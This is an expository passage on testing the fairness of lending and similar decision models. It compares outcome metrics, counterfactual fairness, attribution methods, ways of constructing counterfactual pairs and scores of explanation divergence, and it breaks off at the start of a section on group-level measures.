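# Comparing a model's explanations across counterfactual pairs as a test of fairness

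## Fairness tests, counterfactuals and feature attributions

Explanation consistency is a fairness criterion for machine-learning models used to make decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. It requires that when two people differ only in a protected attribute (a characteristic such as sex or race on which decisions may not lawfully or fairly depend), the explanations of the model's output for the two should match. Suppose a bank's model approves a man and a woman with the same income, debts and credit history. An analyst breaks each approval down into the contributions of the separate entries on the form, and finds that the man's income counted strongly for him, while the woman's debts counted heavily against her and she was approved by a smaller margin. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, use almost this example to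 illustrate what they call procedural bias.

The two people form a counterfactual pair. Analysts build these pairs in several ways, such as editing the sex on one application or finding a real applicant of the other sex with similar finances. The explanations are feature attributions, which are lists of numbers that measure how much each input feature contributed to the output. An explanation divergence is any measure of how far apart two such lists are. Most fairness tests use none of these and compare something simpler.

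### Tests that compare outputs

The most common tests judge a model by its decisions and errors alone, an approach known as outcome fairness. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates. Write $\hat{Y} = 1$ for an approval and $A$ for the protected attribute, coded 0 or 1, and the condition is

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 0) = \Pr(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 1).$$

Demographic parity requires a bank that approves 60% of male applicants to approve 60% of female applicants too. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two objections to this condition. First, a lender can approve equal percentages while choosing carefully among the men and carelessly among the women, which can happen unintentionally if the training data contain few women. Second, where repayment rates differ between the groups, the condition rules out even a model that predicts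 every repayment correctly.

Their alternative, equalized odds, brings in the true outcome $Y$, here whether the person would in fact repay:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = y) = \Pr(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = y), \quad y \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Equalized odds requires men and women to have the same chance of approval among people who would repay, and likewise among people who would default. A perfect predictor meets this requirement. Equal opportunity, a weaker version, applies only to people who would repay.

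Hardt and colleagues call such tests "oblivious" because they use only the predictions, the true outcomes and the group labels, not the features or the formula behind the score. They saw this partly as an advantage, since outsiders often cannot inspect a commercial score, and looking inside forces the auditor to interpret particular features or make causal assumptions about them. They also proved that two situations can produce identical statistics even though features, group and outcome depend on one another differently in each, and people would judge their fairness differently. No oblivious test can tell such situations apart. Explanation consistency tries to avoid this limitation by examining how the model uses its features, but somebody then has to decide which features to compare and against what reference.

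Equal group rates can also coexist with plain unfairness to particular people. For that reason Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a condition on pairs of individuals, which the field now calls individual fairness:

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y).$$

Here $M$ maps each person to a probability distribution over outcomes, $D$ is the distance between two such distributions, and $d$ is how different the two people are for the task. For an approve-or-refuse decision, with the standard statistical distance as $D$, the condition means that two applicants' approval probabilities can differ by at most $d$. If $d$ is 0.05 and one applicant has an 80 per cent chance of approval, the other's chance must lie between 75 and 85 per cent. What the condition permits therefore depends on the choice of $d$, and Dwork and colleagues count justifying that metric among the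 hardest parts of their framework. They imagined that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, put a causal model in the metric's place: a set of equations for which variables influence which. Their condition compares a person with the same person in a world where the protected attribute had been different:

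$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a) \quad \text{for every output } y.$$

Here $x$ is the person's observed features, $a$ is the group they belong to, and $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ is the prediction they would have received as a member of another group $a'$. To compute the right-hand side, the analyst infers the likely values of unobserved background factors from the person's recorded data, sets the protected attribute to $a'$, and uses the equations to recompute the features and then the prediction.

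Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to like red cars. Members of one racial group also tend to like red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. A model that sets prices by colour overcharges that group even though it does not use race, because colour is a proxy, a feature that is not itself protected but carries information about the protected attribute. Changing race in the causal model also changes the likely colour of the car, and therefore the price, so the model fails the test. An auditor who changed only the race on the form and left the car red would see no change in the price. Kusner and colleagues show that, in a linear version of the example, a model that uses both colour and race passes, since it can subtract the part of the colour preference that comes from race.

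Individual and counterfactual fairness use more information about people than the group metrics do, but they still only require the model's outputs to be equal or nearly equal. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, sort pairs by whether the decisions agree and whether the reasoning agrees, and argue that the standard metrics miss pairs with the same decision but different reasoning. This claim is slightly too strong, because they count two decisions as the same when both scores fall on the same side of a threshold. Some of these pairs will have different scores, and comparing the scores would be enough to detect them. Attributions are needed only for the pairs whose scores are also equal.

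### How to compute an attribution

A very small lending model makes the arithmetic easy to check:

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{income} + 1 \times \text{credit history}.$$

If both features are on a scale where zero is the reference value, an applicant at (1, 1), one unit above the reference on each, scores 3. Income contributes two points and credit history one, so the attributions are (2, 1). The reference input (0, 0) is the baseline, the point from which an attribution method measures each feature's contribution. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) explain that a baseline is necessary because people blame an event on a cause by comparing it with what would have happened without that cause, and a model needs some input to represent that absence. For pictures, they suggest a black image. Lending has no equally obvious baseline, since an applicant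 with no income is not neutral.

A neural network has no fixed weights of this kind to read off. The nearest equivalent is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes slightly, but the gradient at the input can mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues give the case of a one-feature function that climbs from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit for a rise that it alone produced. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and multiplies by the distance travelled:

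$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

In the flat-topped case, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the full rise in the output. Software approximates the integral with a sum of gradients at evenly spaced points, and 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5 per cent of the integral. For the lending model, the gradients are 2 and 1 everywhere, and the formula gives (2, 1).

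Integrated gradients also satisfy completeness, the property that attributions add up to the model's output minus its output at the baseline:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

If one model gives two people different scores, their attributions from a common baseline (including any attribution to sex itself) must therefore differ in total by the same amount. But attributions can also differ when the scores are equal. For example, a bank might apply the formula above to men but score women by 1 × income + 2 × credit history. A man and a woman at (1, 1) would both score 3, but her formula, measured from zero, would give her different attributions, (1, 2). The two formulas also give different scores to other applicants, since a man at (2, 0) would score 4 and a woman 2.

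Shapley values take another route. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted them into a method called SHAP. Start from the model's average prediction and reveal the applicant's features one at a time, crediting each feature with the change in the expected prediction. The change can depend on what is already known, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

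$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(B_\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(B_\pi) \right],$$

where $n$ is the number of features, the sum runs over all $n!$ orders $\pi$, $B_\pi$ is the set of features that come before feature $i$ in that order, and $v$ of any set is the expected output given only the features in it. The values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, which is completeness with a different reference. The number of subsets doubles with every extra feature, so a common shortcut, Kernel SHAP, evaluates the model on a sample of subsets and estimates all the values at once by weighted linear regression. It usually fills in the missing features as though they were independent of the known ones, and income and credit history are unlikely to be.

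For a linear model with independent features, the sum simplifies to the feature's weight times (value minus average value). With averages of zero, the applicant at (1, 1) again gets attributions of (2, 1). If the average income rises to 0.5, the same model gives the same applicant attributions of (1, 1).

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs no access to the model's internals. It makes many altered copies of the input by switching off random subsets of its parts, then runs the model on each copy. It fits a simple linear model to the predictions, using only a handful of features and giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients are the attributions. If switching a feature off means setting it to zero, LIME also recovers (2, 1) from the lending model, because a linear fit to a linear formula is exact. On more complicated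 models the fit is approximate, and Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's hand-picked weighting can break the equivalent of completeness. Because the copies are random, a second run can also give somewhat different attributions.

This agreement depends on the model being linear. Suppose a lender scores applicants by the weaker of two qualifications, so someone with values of 1 and 3 gets a score of 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attribute the entire score to the first qualification, while Shapley values split it evenly between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

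They did argue that the straight path makes integrated gradients special among methods that accumulate gradients from baseline to input. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) makes a more modest claim, that other paths keep completeness and may lose only the guarantee that interchangeable features get equal credit. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later work produced counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they re-establish uniqueness using other sets of axioms. In a fairness audit, whether two explanations match therefore depends on the method and baseline the auditor picked as well as on the model.

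### Where procedural fairness came from

Procedural fairness concerns how a decision is made, which here means whether a model weighs features the same way for both groups. In 1975 the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker proposed that litigants' satisfaction with a verdict depends partly on how fair they find the process, regardless of the verdict. Leventhal (1980), in *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?*, considered the wider question of how groups and institutions allocate rewards and resources. Tyler's *What Is Procedural Justice?* lists Leventhal's criteria for a fair procedure as consistency, suppression of bias, accuracy, the chance to correct mistakes, representation of those affected, and conformity with general moral standards. Consistency meant similar treatment and similar outcomes across people, over time, or both.

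When Tyler reviewed the evidence in 1988, four studies had compared Leventhal's criteria, and all four found that consistency mattered most to the people affected by the decisions. One of them separated consistency across people from consistency over time and found that consistency across people mattered more. But Tyler got a different result when he interviewed 652 Chicago residents about recent dealings with the police or the courts. Seven factors independently shaped whether they thought the authorities had acted fairly, including honesty, a chance to state one's case, and absence of bias, but consistency was not one of them. This may be partly because a driver whom the police stop rarely sees how they treat the next one. Loan applicants also rarely see how others are treated, which is some argument for having an auditor make the comparison.

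Machine learning researchers first applied this idea to a model's inputs. In 2018, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, defined a classifier's process fairness as the share of people who consider every feature it uses fair to use. If 70 out of 100 people accept all the features, the classifier scores 0.7, and adding a feature can never raise that score. For each of two criminal-justice datasets, they asked 200 American crowd workers whether using a feature was fair, whether it was fair if it improved accuracy, and whether it was fair if it made one group more likely to be wrongly labelled high-risk. Feature sets that people approved of tended to produce more even error rates between groups, at some loss of accuracy.

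A companion study, *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018), asked people for their reasons. Its surveys, with 576 participants in all, covered the use of ten kinds of information in bail decisions. The ten came from the questionnaire behind COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. A majority judged five of them unfair to use. A person's ratings of a feature on eight properties, such as its relevance, its reliability and whether it reflected a voluntary choice, predicted that person's verdict with over 85 per cent accuracy. Relevance came up in 74 per cent of the justifications in a pilot survey. The two properties closest to discrimination, whether a feature widens disparities and whether group membership causes it, added nothing statistically significant to the prediction. So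 these respondents cared about process, but mostly for reasons that a comparison between men and women would not pick up.

In *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue against judging a model's fairness by its list of inputs. They say that a model can use a sensitive feature and still have a fair decision process, and that surveys are expensive and may give different answers in different populations. They instead define procedural fairness as consistent decision logic across individuals or groups, and measure it with feature attributions. Under this definition, the question for a lender is whether income counts for as much in a woman's application as in a man's, rather than whether the lender may consider income at all.

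## How the counterfactual pairs are made

To compare the explanation of a woman's loan decision with a man's, an auditor must first choose a man to compare her with. There are several ways to find or construct this counterpart, and each holds something different fixed.

### Changing a single entry

The simplest pair is the exact flip, in which the auditor copies the application and changes only the entry for sex or race. This requires no causal theory and no search for a similar person, and any change in the output must come from the changed entry. But, as in the red car example, a flip misses bias that works through proxies. If the model does not take sex as an input, the two explanations will match, apart from any randomness in the attribution method.

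The flipped person may also be rare or absent in the real population. Popoola and Sheppard point out that this can happen when an auditor changes an applicant's race but keeps the postcode, because segregation ties postcode to race. De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, give the example of a man who says that if he were a woman he would be 190 cm tall and weigh 85 kg. When training data contain few such people, the data do little to determine how a model treats them. An auditor could therefore find a large difference in explanations that affects almost nobody.

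### Partners from a causal model

A causal pair also changes the features that the protected attribute influences. It uses the same procedure as counterfactual fairness, and Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, give an example small enough to work by hand. A tax authority predicts fraud from income, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the auditor assumes that nationality affects income:

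$$\text{income} = 0.5 + 0.2N + U.$$

$N$ is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants, and $U$ stands for everything else that affects a person's income. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, so his $U$ must be 0.2. Setting $N$ to 0 and keeping $U$ at 0.2 gives Bob's counterfactual, an immigrant with an income of 0.7.

That partner is only as accurate as the equation. If the coefficient on nationality were 0.1, Bob's partner would earn 0.8. Kusner and colleagues concede that data cannot fully determine the equations, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, even when those include experiments on every variable. Even choosing the causal graph, which shows only which variables influence which, is hard, because ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs.

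Valério and colleagues measured how much an audit depends on the choice of causal graph. They resampled a dataset 100 times, ran an algorithm that infers causal graphs from statistical dependencies, and built partners from every graph it found plausible. In their synthetic data, each person had a group and two other features, and the classifiers used only the two features. When the researchers ruled out graphs in which the features influence the group, moving people from group 0 to group 1 turned 58 per cent of a logistic regression's negative predictions positive, with a 95 per cent interval from 50 to 67 per cent. When they instead ruled out graphs with an arrow from the group to the first feature, the figure fell to 0.4 per cent. With no restrictions, it was about 20 per cent, with an interval from 0 to 60 per cent.

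Something similar happened with Adult, a widely used set of US census records. The unrestricted audit pointed to no discrimination, though with high uncertainty. The researchers then ruled out graphs in which traits such as occupation or education cause a person's sex, a restriction that is hard to dispute, and the audit found bias against women, now with high confidence. The intervals cover only uncertainty about the graph, not about the method's assumption that there are no hidden variables or its use of linear equations on the census data.

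### Matching real people

Many auditors avoid causal models and look for a real person in the other group. Popoola and Sheppard do this in Counterfactual Explanation Consistency, their method for measuring and reducing differences in explanations. The matching works as follows:

1. Choose a set $F$ of "financial" features, such as income and debt-to-income ratio.
2. Divide the training data into four subsets by group and true label, for example women who repaid and men who defaulted.
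3. Standardise each financial feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that features in large units do not dominate.
4. For each person, search the subset with the other group and the same label for the nearest neighbour on the features in $F$.
5. Leave the person unmatched if the distance exceeds a chosen cut-off. Otherwise, take the neighbour's whole record as the partner.

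For a person in group $a$ with label $y$, the partner is the record with index

$$i^* = \arg\min_{i:\; a_i \neq a,\; y_i = y} \lVert z_F - z_{i,F} \rVert_2,$$

where $z_F$ is the person's standardised financial features and $z_{i,F}$ is the same for candidate $i$.

The partner is a real person, so the combination of features is at least possible. But step 5 also includes her postcode, occupation and everything else in her record, and the search didn't limit how far these could differ from his. Popoola and Sheppard accept that explanations can differ somewhat even under a model that treats the groups identically, and say that the quality of the match limits how large this difference can be. They measure that quality on the financial features alone, so we can learn little from it about differences that come from the rest of the record.

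Wang and colleagues match in both directions. To make 100 pairs, they draw 50 people at random from the first group and find each one's nearest neighbour in the second. They then draw 50 from the second group and find their nearest neighbours in the first. This keeps both groups represented. For example, a search that started only from women would almost never select men who earn far more than any woman in the data.

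Their search uses Euclidean distance over the standardised input features, without separating financial features from others. It also ignores the true label and sets no maximum distance, so everyone gets a partner. In a small dataset the nearest person may still be far away, and Wang and colleagues recommend searching among at least 1,000 people.

### Choosing the features and the label

The choice of matching features partly determines which biases an audit can find. Suppose a model marks down applicants from postcodes where mostly black families live. If the auditor matches on postcode, both applicants in a pair get the same penalty and their explanations agree. If the auditor leaves postcode out, the white applicant paired with a black applicant will often live elsewhere, and the penalty will show up as a difference between their explanations. Any harmless difference between the two neighbourhoods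 that the model uses will show up too.

Popoola and Sheppard leave this choice to domain experts and regulatory guidance. A financial feature must reflect ability to repay, be legal to use, and not be a strong proxy for a protected attribute. Applying these rules still takes a lot of judgment. For Adult, they match on capital gains, capital losses, weekly hours and occupation, and exclude education as a possible proxy. Yet they generally advise excluding occupations with a demographic imbalance, and many occupations in Adult's 1994 census data had one. For a dataset of 1,000 German borrowers, they include age as a financial feature, although American law restricts its use in lending. They acknowledge that another list could produce different matches and different scores. Using every feature, as Wang and colleagues do, does not avoid the problem, because a difference of one standard deviation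 in age then counts as much as one in income.

Matching on the true label has different problems. Popoola and Sheppard do it so that both members of a pair are equally creditworthy, but they note that lenders observe repayment only for the people they approved. The label can also reflect past discrimination. Kusner and colleagues give the example of arrest records, where a clean record means only that the police never caught the person, and heavily policed neighbourhoods produce more arrests. Even default, which looks objective, can happen because a prejudiced employer refused to hire the borrower.

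The problem is worse when the label is itself a past decision, such as loan approval, which Popoola and Sheppard give as an example of a label. Suppose a bank's officers approved men with two years in their job but required four years from women. A woman with three years was refused, while a man with three years was approved, so the same-label rule prevents them from being paired. She will instead be paired with a refused man who has less than two years in his job, or with nobody if the matching cut-off is strict. A model trained on these decisions may well learn the double standard, but the matching removes the comparison that would show it.

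### Transported and generated partners

Optimal transport matches whole groups at once. One can picture the men in a dataset as a pile of sand and the women as another pile of a different shape. The method looks for the cheapest way to move the first pile so that it takes the shape of the second, and each man's partner is the point where his grain of sand lands. With squared distance as the cost, the problem is

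$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert X - T(X) \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that } T(X) \text{ has the women's distribution},$$

where $X$ is a man's features and $T(X)$ his partner's. With a single feature, this simply preserves rank: a man at the 90th percentile of male income gets a partner at the 90th percentile of female income. In real samples the groups usually differ in size, and the method may then split one person among several weighted partners.

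De Lara and colleagues applied this to body measurements from 247 men and 260 women. They paired a man of 190 cm and 80 kg with a woman of 177 cm and 59 kg, who is tall for a woman as he is for a man. A nearest-neighbour search would instead look for the woman closest to 190 cm and 80 kg, and might pair the same unusually tall woman with many men.

They also compared transport with a causal model on the records of black and white American law students. The causal model shifted every student's entrance score and earlier grades by fixed amounts, which pushed some partners above the maximum grade average of 4.0. Transport kept partners within the observed range but found poor matches for some students who had unusual scores. Otherwise the two methods behaved similarly. De Lara and colleagues prove that the methods give the same pairs for certain causal models, including common linear ones.

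Transport does without a causal model by assuming that a person's counterpart holds a similar rank in the other group. This treats every difference between the groups as part of what it means to change group. If the women in a bank's files are younger only because the bank recently advertised to young women, transport will still make a man's counterpart younger.

When data are too sparse for real matches, Wang and colleagues generate artificial ones. They fit a kernel density estimate to the other group, which places a small bump of probability on each real member and adds up the bumps. They then draw between 100 and 2,000 artificial people from this estimate and keep the one closest to the applicant. Drawing more candidates helped only a little, and they still prefer real neighbours where the dataset is large enough. Drawing far more would also be undesirable, because the usual bell-shaped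 bumps never fall quite to zero. With enough draws, the closest candidate becomes a near copy of the applicant, and the pair is almost the same as one made by an exact flip.

### One applicant, four partners

An invented applicant shows how much the methods can differ. He earns 65,000 a year and has been in his job for 12 years. Men in the data earn 50,000 on average (standard deviation 10,000) and have been in their jobs for an average of 9 years (standard deviation 3). Women earn 42,000 on average (standard deviation 8,000) and have been in their jobs for an average of 7 years (standard deviation 2). Income and years in the job are independent and normally distributed within each group. In the auditor's causal model, being a woman lowers income by 5,000, and the other differences arise because the women in the data are younger. The matching uses only income and the repayment label.

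The lender's model is group-blind, meaning it applies one formula to everyone and does not take sex as an input. It gives one point per thousand of income and one point per year in the job. The last column shows the differences in the two attributions when both people have the same baseline.

| Method | What it holds fixed | Partner's income and years | Difference in attributions (income, years) |
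|---|---|---|---|
| Exact flip | Every other entry | 65,000; 12 | 0, 0 |
| Causal model | Background factors | 60,000; 12 | 5, 0 |
| Matched on income | Label and, nearly, income | 64,000; 4 | 1, 8 |
| Optimal transport | Position within the group | 54,000; 9 | 11, 3 |

The model is the same in every row, so a difference in attributions cannot by itself show that a model uses different formulas for men and women.

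The methods embody different ideas of who counts as equal, so better data would not make them agree. For example, matching could pair a woman who earns 60,000 with a man who earns the same, while the auditor's causal model implies that she would have earned 65,000 as a man. A lender that adds 5,000 to every woman's income before scoring would treat all the causal pairs equally on income, but would give this woman a higher score than the man matched to her. Kusner and colleagues show algebraically that a predictor can be perfectly fair by their causal definition and still give different results to people from different groups with identical features. The auditor has to decide whether to compare this woman with a man who earns 60,000 or one who earns 65,000.

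### Whether race or sex can change on its own

Some philosophers and social scientists see no clear meaning in the question of what someone would have been like as a member of another race or sex. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) direct this objection at modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal graph is a separate mechanism that can be changed without changing the others.

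Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main case is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants. The gap arose because women more often applied to competitive departments, and it disappeared within departments. The standard causal diagram has one arrow from sex to choice of department and another from sex to admission. It therefore treats sex as a trait that is separate from the choice of department and causes it. They argue that patterns such as men going into mathematics are part of what sex is as a social status, in which case those patterns cannot also be effects of sex.

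They explain the distinction with religion. Belief in papal infallibility neither causes Catholicism nor results from it; it is part of what makes the religion Catholicism. An individual Catholic can reject the belief, and a researcher can describe such a person to an employer. But the belief keeps its Catholic meaning, so the experiment has not separated the effect of being Catholic from the effect of the belief. If sex works the same way, both the exact flip and the causal pair try to isolate something that does not exist separately.

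Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by drawing on the philosophy of social categories and of counterfactual statements. They argue that these methods can require an incoherent theory of what race or gender is, and that the resulting counterfactuals often fail to meet the conditions for being true or false. They advise using counterfactuals more cautiously and offer principles for doing so.

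Kusner and colleagues anticipated some of this and called it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which may be possible even if all of them together are not. For example, researchers can randomise the names on job applications to change the race an employer perceives. This reply works well for narrow claims. An exact flip changes an entry on a form, and an auditor can report how the model responds without any theory of what race is. The reply works less well for a causal pair, which is supposed to describe a whole person who grew up in another group.

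Joshua Loftus, who co-wrote *Counterfactual Fairness*, later helped develop an alternative in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2024). The paper accepts that interventions on race may not make sense, partly because census categories such as race, ethnicity and birthplace help to define one another. Its method keeps the protected attribute fixed and looks for what else would have had to be different for the person to get another outcome. If an employer hires anyone who is qualified or belongs to the majority, a minority applicant can get the job only by being qualified, while a majority applicant can also get it through group membership. The method exposes this discrimination without imagining anyone in another group, but it produces no pair whose explanations an auditor could compare.

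With matching, a simpler option is to drop the counterfactual claim. Popoola and Sheppard write, "We do not claim causal counterfactual validity", and describe their partners as matched stand-ins. An audit then reports only that a model explained its decisions differently for two real people with similar finances, not what either would have been like as a member of the other group. This position is coherent and may be enough for many audits, but it gives up the inference that group membership explains the difference. Popoola and Sheppard do not fully give up that inference, since they say in the same passage that the pairs approximate demographic interventions.

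Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's criticism would still apply to matching. They find the same mistake in adjusting for features that correlate with a group, and in describing features as proxies. Deciding that education is a proxy for sex while weekly hours are a matter of merit requires a view about which differences between men and women count as part of sex, and a matching algorithm cannot supply that view.

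## How the difference between two explanations is scored

For each pair, the attribution method returns two lists of numbers, and the auditor has to turn them into a score. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this. A model can do well on one and badly on another, so anyone reading an audit needs to know which one the auditor used.

### The angle between two explanations

Popoola and Sheppard score a pair by the direction of its two explanations. One can draw an attribution list as an arrow in a space with one axis per feature, so that attributions of (2, 1) go two steps along the income axis and one along the credit-history axis. Counterfactual Explanation Consistency (CEC) starts from integrated gradients, divides each arrow by its own length so that both have length 1, and takes half the distance between the tips:

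$$\Delta_{\mathrm{CEC}}(x, \tilde{x}) = \frac{1}{2} \left\lVert \frac{\mathrm{IG}(x; b)}{\lVert \mathrm{IG}(x; b) \rVert_2} - \frac{\mathrm{IG}(\tilde{x}; b)}{\lVert \mathrm{IG}(\tilde{x}; b) \rVert_2} \right\rVert_2 = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{2(1 - \cos\theta)}.$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the partner of person $x$, $b$ is the baseline and $\theta$ is the angle between the arrows. The tips of two arrows of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the score runs from 0, when the arrows point the same way, to 1, when they point in opposite directions. A model's overall CEC score is the average over all pairs.

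If a model approves one person entirely because of income and another entirely because of credit history, their explanations have nothing in common, but the score is 0.71 rather than 1 because the arrows are at a right angle. A score of 1 requires that every feature that helped one person hurt the other, in the same proportions. An angle of 60 degrees gives 0.5. In the earlier example of a bank with separate formulas for men and women, the attributions (2, 1) and (1, 2) give a score of 0.32.

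Popoola and Sheppard divide by length to remove the size of the attributions, which varies a great deal from person to person. A pair with attributions of (2, 1) and (4, 2) scores 0, even though each feature's attribution is twice as large for the second person. Comparing the model's outputs would still reveal this gap, because completeness implies that the two outputs differ. If two people have the same output, and it differs from the output at the baseline, then attributions with the same direction must also have the same length.

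A more serious problem affects people close to the baseline, whose arrows are very short. For example, if a group-blind lender adds up income and credit history, with a baseline of zero, then applicants at (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1) have arrows that point in opposite directions. The pair gets the worst possible score, even though the applicants are close on both features and no feature moves either applicant's score by more than a tenth of a point. An auditor should look at the lengths of the arrows as well as the angle between them, and could reasonably set aside pairs in which both arrows are very short.

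### Why both people need the same baseline

Explaining each person against the average of their own group is misleading, as Popoola and Sheppard show with an applicant who earns \$60,000 and a partner from the other group who earns \$62,000. The average incomes in their groups are \$50,000 and \$55,000. Suppose the model gives everybody one point per thousand dollars. Measured against their own groups, the applicant gets 60 − 50 = 10 points for income and the partner gets 62 − 55 = 7. The partner earns more but appears to get less credit for it, only because the group averages differ.

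The method requires both explanations to use the same baseline, which is the average of everyone who shares the first person's group and true label. Both incomes are then measured from \$50,000, the attributions are 10 and 12, and the difference of 2 is the real difference in income. When the model weighs a feature equally for both people, subtracting one attribution from the other cancels the baseline and leaves only the difference between the people.

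The rule removes one distortion, but it does not separate unequal weighting from unequal inputs. Suppose the model gives feature $k$ a constant weight $w$ for the first person and $\tilde{w}$ for the partner. With a shared baseline, the difference between their attributions is

$$w(x_k - \tilde{x}_k) + (w - \tilde{w})(\tilde{x}_k - b_k).$$

The first term comes from the difference between the two people, and the second from the difference in weights, which is what the auditor wants to find. The two terms can offset each other. If the partner's weight were only 0.8 points per thousand dollars, the attributions would be 10 and 9.6, a difference of 0.4 points, compared with 2 points when the weights are equal. The second term is also zero if the partner's income equals the baseline, however unequal the weights are.

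The choice of baseline can also change the score. It cancels when raw attributions are subtracted, but CEC first divides each set by its length, and the angle between two arrows depends on where they start. Take the lender that adds up income and credit history, with applicants at (2, 1) and (1, 2). From a baseline of (0, 0), the score is 0.32, the same as the bank with two formulas got for two identical applicants. From a baseline of (−5, −5), it falls to 0.08. Since the baseline depends on the first person's group, the same two people can also score differently depending on which of them the auditor starts with.

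### The four regimes

With the CEC score as the test of reasoning, Popoola and Sheppard's sorting of pairs gives four regimes:

| Regime | Same prediction? | Same reasoning? | Their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Fully fair |
| B | Yes | No | Hidden bias |
| C | No | Yes | Outcome unfair |
| D | No | No | Severely unfair |

Regime C, in which the decisions differ but the explanations match, can occur because CEC compares only the direction of the attributions, not their size. For example, the attributions (2, 1) and (1, 0.5) point in the same direction, so their CEC score is 0, but their totals are 3 and 1.5. A lender that approves anyone with at least 2 points above the baseline would approve the first applicant and refuse the second.

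An auditor needs two cut-offs to place a pair in the table. The cut-off for predictions is the lender's own approval threshold. The cut-off for reasoning has to be a CEC score above which two explanations count as different. The text of the paper does not state this score, but Popoola and Sheppard must have used one, because they report the share of people in regime B to a tenth of a percentage point. The symbol $\tau$ could be mistaken for it, but $\tau$ stands for the approval threshold in one place and the maximum matching distance in another.

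This omission matters because regime B is the paper's main concern. The pair that scored 0.32 shows hidden bias if the cut-off is 0.3 but is fully fair if it is 0.35. A low enough cut-off would put almost every pair of real people in regime B or D, because no two people have exactly the same record. A defensible cut-off would have to exceed the noise floor, which is the divergence that appears between similar people even when group membership plays no part. An auditor could estimate the noise floor by scoring pairs of similar people from the same group.

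### Adding up the differences

Germino, Zhao and colleagues, in *Explanation Difference*, also compare explanations pair by pair, but they keep the sizes. Their measure, EDiff, uses exact flips. For every person in the data, it takes the attributions with the protected attribute set to 0 and again with it set to 1, and adds up the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{EDiff} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j} \left| \phi_j(x_i \mid A = 0) - \phi_j(x_i \mid A = 1) \right|,$$

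where $n$ is the number of people and $\phi_j$ is the attribution to feature $j$. Attributions of (2, 1) and (1, 2) contribute 1 + 1 = 2. Because the absolute value comes before the average, a model that overrates income for half the women and underrates it for the other half cannot balance the two out.

The ideal EDiff is 0, and there is no fixed maximum. EDiff is in the units of the model's output, so an EDiff of 2 is large for a model whose outputs range from 0 to 3 but negligible for one whose outputs go up to 1,000. Germino and colleagues give no cut-off, but they illustrate a good result (0.03) and a bad one (0.43) with two models that predict whether law students will pass the bar exam. It is reasonable to compare those two models because they predict the same thing on the same scale. A comparison with a mortgage model would mean little unless the auditor first put the outputs on a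 common scale.

An ordinary test that compares outputs can detect part of what EDiff measures. If the attributions satisfy completeness, EDiff is at least as large as the average absolute gap between the two outputs. Suppose a lender with a simple additive formula gives every man one extra point. The whole difference appears in the attribution to sex, so EDiff is 1, and flipping the entry for sex and comparing the scores would reveal the same one-point gap. Reporting the average output gap next to EDiff would show how much the explanations add.

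Germino and colleagues calculate the attributions with FastSHAP, a separate neural network that learns to estimate Shapley values in a single pass. They needed this speed because they recalculate explanations throughout training. However, the score also includes FastSHAP's errors wherever these differ between the two versions of a person. Germino and colleagues acknowledge that an explainer cannot fully approximate a neural network and may have its own biases.

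### From pairs to groups

In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard argue that the existing measures are all approximations to a single condition:

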